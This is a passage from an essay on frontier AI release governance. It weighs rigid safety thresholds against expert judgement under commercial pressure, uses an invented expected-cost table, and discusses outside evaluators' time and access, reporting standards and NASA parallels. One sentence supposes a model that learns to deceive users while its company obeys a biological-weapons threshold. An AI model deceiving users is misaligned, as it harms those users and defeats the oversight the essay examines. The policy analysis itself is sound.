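Karnofsky also warns that staff who find a safeguard unreasonable may try to satisfy only the letter of the rule. Suppose a framework requires a month of testing by biologists. A team that considers this pointless can hire the biologists, give them an old set of questions and wait for the month to end. The company has complied, but it has used up time and goodwill that could have gone into a better test.

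Supporters of binding rules have a good answer to the point about pressure, which is that it was strong because the people who would suffer from a pause also decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. The fault was in who made that decision rather than in the rule. According to GovAI, dropping the promise to pause was also a loss, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and keeping it would have been a credible signal that the danger was real. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would probably have less effect.

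Schön would answer the supporters of rules differently, by arguing that someone must choose the problem before a rule can address it. A threshold for help with biological weapons is useful only once somebody has decided that biological weapons are the risk to worry about. However strict that threshold is, a company can obey it perfectly while its model learns to deceive users.

A partial solution is to let staff use their judgement to add caution but not to reduce it. The written threshold would set a minimum, and staff could go beyond it when they noticed something it didn't cover. Anthropic added caution in this way when it withheld Mythos Preview. But a badly chosen minimum stays in force until somebody changes it, and the power to change it brings back the problem at NASA.

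### What each kind of mistake costs

A simple calculation can show what the choice depends on. The numbers are invented. Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, that releasing a dangerous one costs 1,000 and that delaying a safe one costs 10. Experts using their judgement stop 80% of the dangerous models, and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones. The expected cost per model is

0.02 × 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 10 = 4.00 + 0.98 = 4.98.

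A rigid rule catches 90% of the dangerous models but also stops half of the safe ones. It prevents more disasters than the experts do, but the overall result is worse because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. Now suppose that commercial pressure halves the experts' detection rate, from 80% to 40%.

| Policy | Cost of missed dangers | Cost of needless delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement without pressure | 4.00 | 0.98 | 4.98 |
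| Rigid rule | 2.00 | 4.90 | 6.90 |
| Judgement under pressure | 12.00 | 0.98 | 12.98 |
| Delay every model | 0 | 9.80 | 9.80 |

Judgement under this much pressure is worse than delaying everything. The rule is better once the experts' detection rate falls below about 70%, so in this example even modest pressure is enough to make the rule better.

The better choice also depends on other assumptions. As the argument from catastrophe holds, the rule is better if the harm from a wrong release is large enough, in this case above 1,960, even when the experts are under no pressure. If rivals would cause half of the harm anyway, a company's own wrong release adds only 500, and judgement remains better until detection falls to about 51%. Much of the disagreement between Karnofsky and his critics depends on numbers like these, which nobody has measured.

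The table also assumes that pressure does not affect how staff apply the rule, which Karnofsky's account gives reason to doubt. If staff interpreted the rule so generously that it caught only 60% of dangerous models but still delayed half of the safe ones, it would cost 12.90, almost as much as judgement under pressure. It therefore matters who applies the rule, and a company can change that without deciding how strict the rule should be.

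### Outside review and the time it gets

Suppose the company's experts are under pressure and catch 40% of dangerous models, but an outside reviewer who catches 80% can also stop a release. If the experts and the reviewer err independently, and each wrongly stops 10% of safe models, the expected loss falls from 12.98 to 4.26. This is lower than under the rigid rule, or with the company's experts working alone without pressure.

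Reviewers need enough time to reach that detection rate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can only look for obvious weaknesses with the tools they already have, so they are least useful against dangers nobody has thought of yet. In the example, if a short deadline cut the reviewer's detection rate to 50%, the loss would rise to 7.86, more than the loss under the rigid rule.

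Giving evaluators more time also creates problems. The company has to assign staff to work with them, the launch may slip, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the company never releases the version they tested. A review that arrives after the launch avoids these problems but can affect only later decisions. METR published its disagreement about Anthropic's July models in November.

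An outside review adds nothing if it misses everything the company missed, so reviewers also need enough access to form their own judgement. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also retrain it on their own data and see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they can examine and alter those workings fully. Reviewers need information as well as access to the model. In one case, OpenAI gave METR an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful but left METR relying on the company, and NASA's senior reviewers had the same weakness.

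### Recorded reasons and the power to stop

Companies can also make it harder to change a standard unnoticed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under it, a company would state which results would rule an ability in or out, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it had registered this before testing. It would also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and describe any notable disagreements.

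The last two items address weaknesses that a test score alone does not show. A reader of such a report on the first GPT-4o would have learned that staff had roughly a week to test it, and an honest report on Challenger would have included the engineers' objection. Still, McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers the quality of the report, not of the tests. NASA kept plenty of records, but they mostly made each step look reasonable.

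People also have to voice their doubts before anyone can record them, and Klein's premortem is a method for getting them to do so. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. The members then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. The exercise takes little time and makes criticism part of the task at a point when people have usually stopped offering it, but the same people then decide whether to go ahead.

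After the loss of Columbia, the accident board proposed giving some of that power to a technical authority with complete control over engineering questions, its own money from NASA headquarters, and no responsibility for schedule or budget. These details mattered because NASA had already tried something weaker. After Challenger it set up a central safety office, but the office had no direct authority over the safety staff at each space centre, who were funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

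Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has an equivalent for ordinary releases, since the executives who decide are also responsible for the business. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. This would be an easy improvement, but a board that sees only the executives' summary would be in much the same position as NASA's senior reviewers.

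People without a launch target would have no more experience of catastrophic misuse than anyone else, so their intuitions about it deserve no special trust. The reason to let them stop a release is that they lose nothing by doing so. For the same reason, they might stop releases too often, especially if the public would blame them for a disaster but never for a delay. If the outside reviewer in the example stopped half of the safe models, the loss would rise from 4.26 to 7.79, which is higher than under the rigid rule.
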